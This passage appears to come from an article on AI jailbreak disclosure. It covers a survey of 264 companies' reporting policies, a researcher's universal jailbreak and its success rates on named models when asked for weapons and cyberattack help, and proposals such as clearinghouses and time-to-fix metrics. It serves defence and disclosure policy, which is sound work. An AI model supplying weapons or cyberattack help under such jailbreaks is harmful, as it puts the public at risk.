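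Barton-Cooper and Gleave slightly overstate the problem in Anthropic's case when they say that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving weapons. Anthropic tells users that they can email jailbreaks to its safety team, and it lists another address for them in the rules of its security bounty. In those rules, Anthropic also promises researchers an acknowledgement within three business days and protection from legal action, and says it supports their right to publish. But the bounty excludes jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether these promises extend to one that someone emails in.

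### What 264 AI companies' policies cover

Piao and colleagues checked how widespread these exclusions are. They took 264 companies from the research firm Gartner's guides to nine kinds of AI product, and searched each company's website, bounty platforms and the wider web for its reporting policy. Where a company had a policy, they recorded which flaws it accepted or refused. To check that their categories were clear, two researchers independently classified the same 100 passages and agreed closely.

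Of the companies studied, 40% paid for reports of flaws, 16% had a formal reporting programme without rewards, and 8% gave only a contact address. The team found no reporting channel at the other 36%. Only 18% of the companies mentioned AI flaws.

Only three of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports about them. By comparison, all nine that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports about it, as did ten of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection. The jailbreak figure comes from very few companies, so if one more had accepted such reports, the share would have risen from 27% to 36%.

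The overall numbers also give a small software company as much weight as Google. Among companies that provide models, 48% mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no reporting channel. Many of the others build products on someone else's model, so they may be unable to fix a jailbreak in their chatbot. Piao and colleagues recommend that these companies forward reports to the model's developer or say whose model they use, so researchers know whom to contact.

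A company's policy also doesn't always match what it does. The maker of Cursor, a programming tool, has fixed AI flaws even though its policy never mentions them. The team counted Google and Meta among the nine companies most supportive of AI reports, although neither accepts jailbreaks in its bounty. The team couldn't see the terms of private programmes, and its data ends in August 2025, before Anthropic opened its cyber programme.

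Policies that mentioned AI were more likely than others to give a timeline for responding to reports (65% versus 31%), and far more likely to promise researchers legal protection. But a company can reply on time without fixing the jailbreak, and the study didn't measure how often reports led to fixes.

### One jailbreak, several companies

Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak on September 9, 2025, while working on other safety research. He needed two or three hours to get it working reliably on one model, and about three days to confirm that it worked unchanged on three of four leading models. He started contacting the affected companies that month.

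SpaceXAI sent only an automated reply to Barton-Cooper's email about chemical weapons. He and Gleave say that getting other developers' attention has required personal contacts on the right teams, which most researchers don't have. Barton-Cooper says some developers have since fixed the jailbreak, while others kept releasing new models without dealing with it.

In 2026 he tested the jailbreak on 23 models from seven companies, using 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. An automated judge scored the answers, and he counted only those with the highest possible score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, gave such answers to more than 95% of the requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released months after he began reporting the jailbreak, did so for 25% or 34%, depending on its settings. The jailbreak works much less often on the newer model, but it still works, and it is unclear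 whether his report reached the engineers who could have acted on it.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered every request, while three of its newer models answered none. Meta's models improved almost as much between Llama 4 Maverick and Muse Spark 1.1. These results are good evidence that developers can block this kind of jailbreak, but weaker evidence that reporting it helped, because both companies had also strengthened their safeguards in general.

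SpaceXAI's results are the most surprising. In the autumn of 2025, Grok 4 was among the models that Barton-Cooper could jailbreak most reliably. When he tested it again, it gave top-scoring answers to only 11% of the requests. His first tests were less systematic, so the exact drop is uncertain, but the company seems to have added safeguards to the model after releasing it, possibly because of his email. If a company fixes a jailbreak without replying, the researcher can't tell whether it ignored the report, and so doesn't know whether to keep pressing.

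A tester could check whether a report led to a fix by temporarily leaving a second jailbreak unreported for comparison. Suppose a tester finds two unrelated jailbreaks that work on Tarn 2, one 90% of the time and the other 80%. The tester reports only the first and tries both again two weeks later. If the first now works 2% of the time and the second 75%, the report probably led to the fix. If both have fallen to 2%, Tarn has probably improved its safeguards generally. The tester should report the second jailbreak immediately after this retest, or as soon as it is found if it could help someone make a weapon of mass harm.

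Barton-Cooper published his results at least ten months after he began reporting the jailbreak, much longer than the few months usual in software. He gave the success rates for each model and named the general kinds of technique, but withheld the prompt. Affected companies and government safety institutes can ask him for a fuller version.

He reasoned that earlier papers had already described every technique he used, and that the results would help people working on defences and inform the public. He also recognised that naming vulnerable models might lead attackers to them, but decided publishing was still worthwhile. He disclosed a sensible amount, but he had to decide largely by himself. Another researcher with the same jailbreak might have published the prompt in frustration, or said nothing.

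### Remedies and the missing time-to-fix figures

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) recommends a standard form for reporting AI flaws, broad reporting programmes with legal protection for researchers, and a shared system for sending reports to everyone affected. The team included experts in software security, machine learning and law.

In a poster about the work, Longpre and colleagues say that the form should be quick to fill in and give developers what they need to confirm and reproduce a flaw. For a jailbreak, that would have to include the exact version of the model and the number of attempts and successes, so that an engineer who tried the jailbreak five times without success wouldn't dismiss the report. A dated form would also make it harder for a company to dispute when it learned of the problem.

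Legal protection matters because testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's rules, so a person who reports a jailbreak may be admitting to a violation. An attacker who got caught could claim to be a researcher to get the same protection. Companies can limit this by protecting only people who report promptly and take no more harmful material than they need to prove the flaw. Anthropic's security bounty already sets similar conditions for ordinary software flaws.

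Companies could also let their confidentiality agreements expire. Under Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal, harmful outputs and full prompts would stay secret, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. Researchers could also warn governments and other affected companies at any time. OpenAI and Anthropic could do this by rewriting their terms. The change would produce some figures on how long fixes take, but probably not representative ones, since researchers whose reports had not led to a fix would have the most reason to publish.

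In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process. This would give an experienced outside body a record of each report. However, companies don't have to cooperate, and the project is at an early stage. The center's staff would also probably need outside help to judge whether a model's instructions for making a weapon were accurate.

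The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would publish totals, accept reports all year, grade them, notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set the embargo. Researchers would have to submit a report only once, whereas Anthropic now asks anyone who finds a flaw in several companies' services to report it to each of them separately. But the companies would pay for the rewards, which would give them some influence over a body meant to judge them. A single store of working jailbreaks would also be an attractive target for thieves, so the clearinghouse would have to protect it at least as well as the companies protect theirs.

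| Remedy | Would an outsider know when the company got the report? | Would anyone outside the company check the fix? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard report forms | Yes, the researcher would | No |
| Legal protection for researchers | No change | Researchers could do so at less risk |
| Agreements that expire | Yes, and the researcher could publish the date | Only if the researcher tried the jailbreak again |
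| FLARE-AI | Yes, the CERT Coordination Center would | Only if the centre or the researcher did so |
| A clearinghouse | Yes | Yes, if retesting were part of its job |

Only the clearinghouse would be likely to produce figures that people could use to compare companies, because it would have both dates for every report it received. FLARE-AI could do much of the same if companies took part and somebody retested their fixes. Either body should measure

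time to fix = date an outsider confirmed the fix − date the company received the report

If the company chose the end date instead, it could count the jailbreak as fixed as soon as it had blocked the exact prompt in the report. The outsider should confirm a fix only after trying variants that the company hasn't seen. New models need testing too, since a jailbreak that no longer works on Tarn 2 may work on its successor.

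An average fix time can still mislead if it leaves out jailbreaks that nobody has fixed. Suppose two companies, Tarn and Quill, each receive ten reports. Tarn fixes all ten within 30 days, taking 20 days on average. Quill fixes four easy ones in five days each and leaves the other six open. Quill's average is only five days because the calculation excludes the six open reports. Customers would learn much more from the share of reports fixed within 30 days, which is 100% for Tarn and 40% for Quill.

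These figures would be of little use to attackers. Quill's slowness in fixing jailbreaks would help an attacker only after somebody reported the flaw, which the attacker has no reason to do. The main risk is identifying a jailbreak that still works, so the clearinghouse could publish totals for each company without describing any open case.

OpenAI and Anthropic could publish the share of reported jailbreaks they fixed within 30 and 90 days without waiting for a clearinghouse, because they should already know when most reports arrived and when they put a fix in place. An outside auditor could check the dates and retest a sample of the fixes. The figures would cover only the reports the companies chose to accept, so the companies should also publish how many they rejected or left unanswered.
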